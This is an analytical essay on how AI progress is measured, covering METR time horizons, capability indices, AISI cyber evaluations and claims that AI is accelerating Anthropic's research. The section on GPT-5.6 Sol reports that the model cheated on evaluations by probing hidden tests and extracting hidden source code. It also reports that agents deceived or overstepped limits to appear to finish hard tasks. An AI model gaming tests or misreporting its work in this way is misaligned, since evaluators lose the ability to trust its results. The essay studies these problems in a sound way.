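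This was a poor benchmark for the purpose. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems were flawed, many because their tests rejected correct solutions. *How good is Mythos?* concludes that a score much above 84% requires memorised answers, cheating or luck. To reach 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the flawed problems. Anthropic disputes that memorisation was the main reason for the model's improvement on such benchmarks. Even without memorisation, converting scores near 100% into horizons is unreliable, because the result depends on whether a few remaining problems are solvable.

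The table compares these forecasts with a simple continuation of the trend, which starts from Opus 4.6's horizons of 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, and doubles them every 131 days.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the slope ratio | 87 hours | not given |
| Fitted to AECI scores | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Inferred from SWE-bench Verified | 34.4 hours | 11 hours |
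| Trend continued for 61 days | 16.6 hours | 1.6 hours |
| METR's measurement | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) | 3.1 hours |

Only the 87-hour forecast and the 69-hour version of the SWE-bench calculation fall outside METR's interval, so the 50% result rules out little. The continued trend appears to match the result almost perfectly, but METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, so it might have reported a similar figure for a model with a true horizon of 40 hours.

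METR has more tasks in the range that determines the 80% horizon. Todd had singled out this figure in advance and expected about 6 hours if the AECI jump was real. The measured value was 3.1 hours, roughly half what the AECI implied but almost twice what the trend implied. A participant in an online discussion had used the gain on SWE-bench Pro to predict 2.5 to 4 hours, which proved to be the most accurate approach.

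At the earlier rate, the 80% horizon would have taken about six months to grow from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes to Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours. It took two months, which puts Mythos Preview about four months ahead of the earlier trend. But the 70-minute estimate may have been too low, and METR's alternative estimate of 90 minutes reduces the lead to a little over two months.

Marcus objected to the excitement about METR's chart because 50% success is a low standard. He is right that 3 hours of fairly reliable work is much less impressive than 16 hours of work that fails half the time, but the jump is easier to see at 80% success. The 80% horizon more than doubled in two months, while METR's 50% measurement is compatible with no jump at all.

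*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gave another reason to expect a horizon above 40 hours. Anthropic has a set of AI research tasks with scores that it considers equivalent to 40 hours of expert work, and Mythos Preview reached that level on two out of three. One of these tasks is to make a piece of code run faster, and a 300-fold speedup counts as 40 hours of work. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup. But Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had already reached 427-fold with experimental software around it, and METR estimated that model's horizon at 12 hours. Passing the threshold was therefore not good evidence of a 40-hour horizon.

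### The cyber trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a test system. In November 2025, it estimated that they were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

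AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. It reports horizons at 80% success, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt.

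AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, including everything the model reads and writes. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. The limit keeps the results comparable over time but makes every model look weaker than it could be. Newer models gain the most from extra tokens, so the limit probably also makes recent progress look slower than it was.

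The 4.7-month estimate did not depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. However, AISI thought it was too early to tell whether the two new models had started a faster trend or were an isolated break from the old one. Both models succeeded on nearly all the longest tasks, so the upper limits of their time horizons were very uncertain. Few people had attempted those tasks for comparison. The two models were also released only 16 days apart, so AISI had no later measurement to show whether growth had continued at the higher rate.

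AISI also counts how often models complete two simulated attacks on small, undefended company networks. The first version of Mythos Preview it tested completed the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed the second. GPT-5.5 had the same results. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

No earlier model had completed either simulation, which made the change look more abrupt than it was. *How good is Mythos?* notes that Opus 4.6 had completed 28 of the first simulation's 32 steps in its best attempt. As with other pass/fail scores, a fairly small improvement was enough to turn zero completions into several.

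Two attempts to combine the cyber evidence produced very different estimates of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend. *How good is Mythos?* pooled the public cyber results available in early May and estimated a lead of 0.75 months, with the upper end of its range at 2.6 months. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and estimated a lead of seven months, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13. On that index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

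The two analyses differ partly because they relied on different versions of the model. Many of the early results came from a preliminary version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Epoch AI's seven-month figure is for the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April.

The benchmarks had changed too. *How good is Mythos?* called CyberGym the strongest evidence against a jump, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI thinks both were close to the highest achievable score on CyberGym, so the benchmark couldn't show much difference between them. Newer, harder benchmarks clearly separated the two models.

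For these reasons, Epoch AI's estimate is the better one, though its wide interval leaves the size of the lead uncertain. The estimate also applies mainly to exploiting known weaknesses, and Epoch AI found much less evidence of a jump in finding unknown ones. In April, 21 organisations reported 142% more serious weaknesses than their 2025 level, and in May they reported 262% more. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses for the same money.

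### Why the measures disagreed

Mythos Preview improved much more at some kinds of work than others. According to *How good is Mythos?*, it was about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro and 1.2 months ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. On BrowseComp, which tests searching the web for obscure facts, it scored 86.9%, below GPT-5.5 Pro's 90.1%. An index of mostly coding tasks would therefore show a larger jump than one with a broader mix.

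This probably explains part of the gap between the AECI and the public index. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's. The results for Opus 4.7 fit that guess. It was slightly above Anthropic's own trend, but it scored 155.9 on the public index, only about a point more than Opus 4.6 and almost four points below the trend for the field.

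Model size is the most likely reason for the jump. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous models, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times as large. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also mentions leaked information that described a new class of models above Opus. Moving to a larger class can produce a big gain once, but a company can't make its models five times as large every two months.

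It is less clear whether the model was unusually large for its time. Greenblatt guessed that training it took about 10^27 arithmetic operations, roughly in line with Epoch AI's long-running trend in training compute. If so, Anthropic made a big step up from its own earlier models while the industry as a whole stayed on trend. That would fit the large lead on the AECI and the small one on the public index.

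The choice of date also affects the size of the lead. Analysts usually date a model by its general release, but Mythos Preview didn't have one, so they used its announcement. *Claude Mythos Preview*, another page of notes on the system card, records that Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Counting from that date would add six weeks to the lead on every measure. But developers also use other models internally before releasing them, so it would be unfair to do this for only one model.

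Dating Mythos Preview by general release instead would shorten its lead by at least four weeks, because the public still had no access to the model when *How good is Mythos?* came out. That could erase the one-month lead on the public index, but not the five-month lead on the AECI. A developer can also use the extra time before release to improve the model, as AISI's results for the two versions show.

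### What later models showed

The public index continued along its existing trend. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro, released 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced, a score of 161.7, slightly above the highest estimate for Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5 raised the record to 162.5 in June, half a point above the trend line, and no model had beaten it in the data Epoch AI collected on 1 September. If horizons had doubled every month from April, with each doubling worth 5 points, the index would have risen about 24 points by then, but the record was only 4 points higher than in March.

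Mythos Preview's gains in cybersecurity lasted, but later models did not keep improving as quickly. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, and described it as only modestly better on cyber tasks. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 36.7%. Claude Opus 4.8, released between the two, succeeded in 16.6%, and Anthropic (2026) said the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

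Mythos Preview's successor kept the gain, so the jump was not just measurement noise. A level shift for Anthropic's largest models fits these results better than a lasting change in slope, although nine weeks is a short time for telling them apart.

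## GPT-5.6 Sol: when the test runs out of hard tasks

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its revised task suite and got three very different time horizons from the same attempts, depending on how it scored those in which the model had cheated. The table shows each horizon and the doubling time it would imply since Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours and came out 141 days before METR's report.

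| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | none (slight decline) |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 55 days |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given | 31 days or less |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, under METR's usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. If cheating is instead counted as success, Sol's horizon is nearly seven working weeks. Depending on the rule, a forecaster could therefore conclude that progress had stalled or that it had become several times faster.

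METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI that Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models. That approach is sensible when the measurement is poor, but it means Sol can't count as evidence about whether the trend continued, because the estimate was partly based on the trend. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

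### What counted as cheating

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It says the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

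METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for suspicious attempts. Several people then review each flagged attempt and decide whether to change its score. If a model cheats often, its horizon therefore depends partly on how much cheating METR catches and what the reviewers decide.

Other models cheated too. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents had cheated in some of the apparently successful attempts at long tasks, and when a task was hard they routinely deceived or overstepped their limits to complete it or to appear to have completed it. If cheating is concentrated in hard tasks, it affects the attempts that determine a strong model's horizon.

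All three scoring rules can distort the time horizon. Counting cheating as failure makes the horizon too short if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts makes it too long if the model cheated mostly on tasks it would otherwise have failed. Counting them as successes credits the model for finding loopholes, which is a real skill but not the one the human times measure.

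The 95% intervals don't include this uncertainty, because METR calculates each one after choosing a rule. The upper limit under the usual rule is 40 hours, well below the 71 hours that METR got by discarding the same attempts.

### Why a strong model has no upper limit

As with Opus 4.6, METR needs failures on long tasks to set an upper limit, but only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. At METR's usual six attempts per task, that makes about 30 attempts in the range where the best models should begin to fail.

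An invented example shows what happens without those failures. Suppose a test has ten 4-hour tasks and ten 16-hour tasks, and a model solves nine of the 4-hour ones. The table shows the model's fitted 50% horizon for different results on the 16-hour tasks. The last column adds ten 64-hour tasks, of which the model solves two.

| 16-hour tasks solved | Horizon without 64-hour tasks | Horizon with 64-hour tasks |
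|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 22 hours | 22 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 38 hours | 25 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 171 hours | 29 hours |
| 9 of 10 | no limit | 34 hours |

With only two task lengths, the logistic curve passes exactly through both success rates. At 4 hours, nine successes out of ten give odds of 9 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 2.20. At 16 hours, eight out of ten give odds of 4 to 1, whose logarithm is 1.39. The log odds therefore fall by 0.81 over two doublings of task length, or 0.41 per doubling. Falling another 1.39 to zero, where success is 50%, takes 3.42 more doublings, so the horizon is 16 × 2^3.42, or 171 hours.

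If the model solves nine out of ten tasks of each length, the fitted curve is flat at 90% and never reaches 50%. The results don't show where the model's success rate would start to fall, so the flat curve doesn't mean it can do tasks of any length. The eight failures on 64-hour tasks provide evidence of where the rate falls, so one extra success moves the horizon by a few hours instead of by more than a hundred.

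The same example can reproduce the pattern in Sol's results. Suppose the model honestly solves five of the 16-hour tasks, fails two and cheats on three, and the test has no 64-hour tasks. Counting the three cheated attempts as failures gives a horizon of 16 hours. Discarding them leaves five successes out of seven and a horizon of 43 hours. Counting them as successes gives 171 hours, more than ten times the first estimate, although only three of the 20 attempts are scored differently.

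Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours looks no worse than those of earlier models because METR scored cheated attempts as failures, which gave the fit some of the failures it needs at long task lengths. When METR discarded those attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper limit rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

The scoring rule mattered less for GPT-5.4, a slightly older model. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives it a horizon of 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours with cheating allowed. This is a weak source, because it is an AI-generated news item. The two figures differ by a factor of 2.3, compared with at least 24 for Sol.

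### False accelerations and false slowdowns

Suppose three models come out at equal intervals and solve six, seven and eight of the ten 16-hour tasks. Without the 64-hour tasks, their horizons are 22, 38 and 171 hours. The horizon appears to grow by 0.8 doublings and then by 2.2, as if progress had sharply accelerated. This apparent acceleration disappears if each model also attempts the ten 64-hour tasks and solves two, because the horizon then grows by about 0.2 doublings both times.

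Capping the estimates keeps them from exploding but causes the opposite error. Suppose four models released at four-month intervals have true horizons of 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, and an analyst records every horizon above 16 hours as 16. A line fitted to the recorded values has a doubling time of 13 months instead of four. Progress would appear to slow just as the models reached the limit of the test.

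Leaving out models that are hard to measure can also make progress look slower. METR publishes a horizon for a public model once it has an estimate it considers reliable. The August 2026 copy of its chart had no entries for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Sol. Limited staff time explains some gaps, but if the strongest models are the hardest to measure, the newest part of the chart will tend to understate what the best models can do.

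These problems also make forecasts difficult to check. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted how long the longest horizon would be at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives her median as 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Sol's horizon was below the 15-to-40-hour range under METR's usual rule, but under either of the other rules it was already above that range six months before the forecast date.

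Before Sol, critics of METR's chart argued that its intervals were too wide to rank neighbouring models. They noted that the intervals for GPT-4 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly better. The usual reply is that the models are tested on the same tasks, so comparisons between them are more certain than the intervals suggest. That reply is weaker when models cheat at different rates. Under the usual rule, Sol's interval lies almost entirely within Opus 4.6's (5 to 66 hours) and covers most of Mythos Preview's (8.5 to 55 hours), so the suite can't establish which of the three is best.

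Marcus objected in May that METR had run out of tasks only for the 50% standard and that a higher success rate would leave plenty of room to measure progress. He was right about the models of the time. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, and the 2.4 doublings needed to reach 16 hours would take about ten months if the horizon doubles every 131 days, or seven months if it doubles every 89. Switching to 80% therefore postpones the problem by less than a year, and reviewers still have to decide whether each cheated attempt was a success. A 99% horizon would leave more room, but METR says it would require many more short tasks and would be much more sensitive to broken ones.

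### Longer tasks and estimated times

Adding longer tasks is the most direct remedy. It keeps the same unit and fitting method, so the results can extend the existing line. But people have to write the tasks and establish how long they take, and METR's original human timings took several researcher-years and were still incomplete. According to one reply to the critics, the difficulty of building such tasks grows exponentially with their length, and longer tasks are also less realistic because few jobs that take more than 16 hours are self-contained.

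Estimating how long people take on tasks is cheaper than timing them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how much errors in these times matter. METR treats each task's length as exact, so the analysis added the uncertainty from few successful attempts, failed attempts, and tasks that no person completed.

The horizons were much less robust than the trend. Taking failed human attempts into account lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the 131-day rate. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

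This is good support for using estimated times to measure a long-run trend, unless METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. In that case, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and correcting them would raise the horizons of the newest models most and make the trend steeper. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR. The same problem arises when experts estimate times for the longest tasks and METR measures times for the shorter ones, because a difference between the two methods would appear as a bend in the trend where the estimated tasks begin.

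Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside horizons as test suites grow. These plots can show whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. If 60-hour tasks are hardly harder for AI than 30-hour tasks, for example, measured horizons will rise quickly through that range even if models improve only slightly.

### MirrorCode

MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, avoids some of the work of writing long tasks by using existing programs. An agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original source code. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job Epoch AI thought would take a human engineer weeks.

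METR estimated the same model's horizon at 12 hours, but the two results are compatible. An existing program gives the agent an unusually complete description of what to build and makes progress easy to check. A METR employee acknowledged that the tasks were less representative than those in the main suite, and that models had partly saturated the benchmark before it was finished.

MirrorCode can therefore show that models complete some very long projects, and testing a series of models on it could show how fast that ability grows. But its results shouldn't simply be appended to METR's trend line. If most of the long tasks in a suite came from MirrorCode, models would appear to jump from hours-long tasks to weeks-long ones because the type of work had changed.

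### The expenditure horizon

In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring agents in money instead of time. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement on an optimisation problem. The agent is better value below that budget, and the human is better value above it. METR expects this crossover because agents soon run out of improvements they can find, while humans keep making gains.

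METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. An agent that improves the record by 1.2% for $3,000 has an expenditure horizon of $3,000, because the same gain would cost $3,000 in human work.

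METR started its agents from a record set in March 2026 and gave them budgets of up to about $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to beat the record, but when METR ran their final versions again, the gains were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 really did improve on the record, by about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to a little over $3,000.

A continuous score measures how much the agent achieved on each attempt, so METR needs fewer attempts to tell two models apart than it would with pass or fail. The measure also includes the cost of experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the spending in most runs. Errors in the cost of human work should affect all models in roughly the same way and leave their relative positions unchanged.

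This measure can't yet provide a doubling time. A horizon of zero has no logarithm, and one contest with two positive results is too little data to fit a trend. A future series could also show a false slowdown. If agents help set the public record, the next agent starts after the easiest improvements have been made, so its horizon will be shorter even if it is just as capable. METR therefore wants starting points with little previous work by agents, but an older starting point increases the risk that a model has already seen the later solutions.

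The expenditure horizon also becomes undefined if agents are better value than people at every budget, because the two curves no longer cross. This would mean that agents could replace people on that problem at any level of spending, whereas an unlimited time horizon can result simply from a test with too few hard tasks.

### The November 2026 update

METR published its replacement measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). MIT Technology Review reported that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on tasks that a program can check was still exponential.

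*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier measurements. Astra came out in September 2026, 556 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of one hour. Over that period, doubling every 3.6 months gives a horizon of about 34 hours, while the 131-day doubling time gives 19 hours and the 89-day doubling time gives 76.

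The update also makes the highest estimate for Sol hard to believe. If Sol had reached 270 hours in June, OpenAI's next flagship model would have had a horizon only about one-seventh as long. Working backwards from 40 hours at the new doubling time gives about 26 hours for late June, which is inside the intervals for both of METR's lower estimates. This check is rough because it assumes a steady trend, and because a different mix of tasks can change every model's horizon.

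Longer tasks don't fix another limitation. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks over the messier work people do in practice. METR's new open-ended tasks partly address this. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

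The evaluation-design task has the opposite problem to the old suite. Because it is scored pass/fail, a series of zeros can't show how fast models are improving, and the first useful design may look like a sudden jump. Graded scores for failed attempts would show whether the designs had been getting better.

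## Anthropic's models since October 2025: has the pace of progress doubled?

On 5 November 2026, two weeks before it published its new time horizons, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. The main published measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

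METR also gave a broader judgement, which draws on evidence it could not publish. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate (quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave it scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and of improvements in training methods, internal surveys, counts of code written, and about 15 interviews with staff. METR wrote a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can therefore partly examine the AECI result, but must take much of the explanation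 for it on trust.

### A single step or a steeper slope

Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend line, which rose by 13.6 points a year. Suppose Anthropic's best score jumped by 5.8 points in April 2026 and then kept rising at the old rate. A straight line from the October 2025 score to the latest score would have a slope ratio of 1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × 0.5), or 1.85, in April 2026, but only 1.43 in October 2026.

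A line fitted to all the models gives a higher ratio. If models arrive evenly over *T* years and the jump comes *s* years after the start, a separate least-squares line through them is steeper than the old line by

6 × 5.8 × *s* × (*T* − *s*) / *T*³ points a year.

If the jump comes halfway through a twelve-month period, that is 8.7 points a year, and the slope ratio is 1.64. The fitted line starts below the early scores and ends above the late ones, so it rises more than the scores did. If the new line must start where the old one ended, the ratio is 1.48.

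A single jump could produce a ratio of 1.64, which is inside METR's interval because the interval starts at 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, 1.64 is less than one standard error below METR's estimate of 1.9. The interval is good evidence that Anthropic's scores rose above the earlier trend, but on its own it is weak evidence about whether the gap is still growing.

The April scores can't distinguish a single jump from a steeper slope either. If the slope had risen to 1.9 times the old rate in October 2025, the best model would have been 6.1 points above the old line six months later, almost exactly where Mythos Preview was. By October 2026, a single jump would leave the best model 5.8 points above the old line, while the steeper slope would put it 12.2 points above. Scores from later models are therefore more useful than the ratio for telling the two explanations apart.

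Comparing Anthropic's own April test with METR's figure favours continued gains over a single jump. Anthropic found a slope ratio of 2.00 with a breakpoint at Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025. METR's figure is 1.9, and its later period is roughly twice as long. If one jump had caused the whole increase, doubling the later period would have halved the ratio's excess over 1, bringing the ratio down to about 1.5. The comparison is rough because Anthropic has since corrected the scale and both fits depend on which models they include.

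### What the unreleased models add

Much of the evidence for those continued gains comes from models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October 2026.

Zvi accepts that the released models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and its later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. If Mythos Preview had been the only change, new data should have lowered the estimate, although the three estimates may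 not be fully comparable.

Some of the gain may still have been a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the points well. The slope was 1.69 times the old one if it started ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use the model. A jump followed by a steeper slope has the same form as Epoch AI's separate trends for reasoning models and other models.

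The table compares three explanations, using the 13.6-point trend as the old rate and assuming that the jump came halfway through the year.

| Explanation | Points above the old line in October 2026 | Slope ratio, first to last score | Expected gain over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 5.8 points | 5.8 | 1.43 | 13.6 points |
| The same jump, then 1.63 times the old slope | 10.1 | 1.74 | 22.2 points |
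| 1.9 times the old slope since October 2025 | 12.2 | 1.90 | 25.8 points |

The last two rows differ by only 2.1 points in October 2026. That is close to the gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points that dprkay finds between models that share a date on METR's chart, which dprkay suspects are different versions of the same underlying model. Index scores can therefore hardly distinguish the two explanations. For a forecast, the choice between them matters less than whether the slope changed at all, because both predict much faster growth than a single jump does.

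Different groups of models also give different slopes. The recent Opus models alone rise by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The Opus models are weaker but would soon overtake the Mythos models if both rates continued. According to dprkay, Anthropic may be training Opus models on the outputs of Mythos models (distillation), which would let the Opus models catch up for a while. The slope also depends on where the line starts. Opus 4.7 was back near the old trend in April, so a line that starts there includes the whole recovery.

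Like Mythos Preview, unreleased models have no general release to date them by. Suppose that Model 4 is dated by the end of its training, and that Anthropic normally releases a model two months after that. Dating Model 4 by its expected release, to match the others, would spread the same 25.8-point gain over 14 months instead of 12, and the ratio calculated from the first and last scores would fall from 1.9 to 1.63. A line fitted to many models would change less, unless most of the recent ones had the same problem.

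Counting unreleased models only in the later period would also exaggerate the acceleration. Anthropic has presumably always had models in testing that were slightly better than its public ones. Besides the three recent models, METR's chart includes an unreleased one from 2022, but press accounts mention none from 2024 or 2025. If the gap between unreleased and public models adds 1.65 points to the latest score, the middle of dprkay's range, removing it would lower the ratio to 1.78. Neither problem is large enough to eliminate the acceleration, but each is large compared with the difference between a ratio of 1.7 and one of 1.9.

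### The rate before October 2025

The slope ratio also depends on the earlier rate. According to Infobae, METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate was 16 points a year instead of 13.6, the recent rate of 25.8 points a year would be 1.6 times the normal rate.

Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the scores can exaggerate the change, as it did in Ho and colleagues' simulations. October 2025 comes shortly before a run of strong Claude models, so picking that date because of them makes the speed-up look larger than it would if the date had been fixed beforehand. The risk is smaller here than it was for Mythos Preview, because a year of later models now contributes to the slope.

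Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, because of what the index measures, METR's conclusion may hold only for tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not for messier work. In that case, the acceleration would be real but limited to a narrower range of work. METR also sees a possible error in the other direction, because progress could speed up beyond the rate in the current data if AI takes over more research tasks.

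### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls the figure uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The acceleration is the part of the current pace above the old rate. If the current pace is 1.9 times the old rate, AI would contribute 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and other causes would contribute 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. This calculation assumes that the contributions add, but they may reinforce each other.

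The 80% figure applies to October 2026, not to the whole year. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. So something else could have started the acceleration, with AI sustaining it. Anthropic could also be right that help from AI didn't cause the Mythos Preview jump, even if AI now causes most of the acceleration.

METR says it is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Compute kept growing and contributing to better models, but growth at the old rate can't explain a faster pace. This finding seems to conflict with Todd's suggestion that Mythos Preview may have been better because Anthropic made it much larger. They could both be true if, as dprkay proposes, Mythos Preview was on the existing compute trend and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. METR's finding leaves open whether Anthropic changed how it divided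 its compute between different kinds of training.

Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one of them considered it the most important factor. dprkay guesses that the number of people working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. But Anthropic was also hiring before October 2025, so hiring can explain an acceleration only if it sped up or the new people were unusually productive. Another researcher favoured a non-AI factor, but Anthropic removed the details from the published report.

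As that missing detail shows, the redactions make it hard to tell what caused the speedup. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. This reason is plausible, but Anthropic has still removed the evidence needed to compare the possible causes.

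METR's judgement still deserves weight. It takes donations and no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to models and computing credits. Zvi reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreements within the team. Even for a reader who trusts METR completely, 80% is a rough estimate.

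### Help with research and research without people

Anthropic's automation index tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, based on ratings by Claude models. Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated the index and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research in mid-2027.

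The index measures a share of work, so it can't be converted directly into a speed. If Claude had taken over 26% of the work completely and finished it instantly, the rest would have taken people 74% of the original time. That is a speedup of 1.35 times, well short of a doubling. A larger speedup would require AI to also help with the work that people still lead.

Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. According to CNA, METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. The automation index could therefore rise quickly without a matching rise in the AECI if Claude first took over work that had not been limiting progress.

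### What staff surveys can establish

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the index does. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls and interviews, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in May, in a review of the company's February risk report. It objected that the survey had too few respondents, and to how finely the survey divided the answers and how it framed the questions. METR thought the results revealed little about the overall level of risk.

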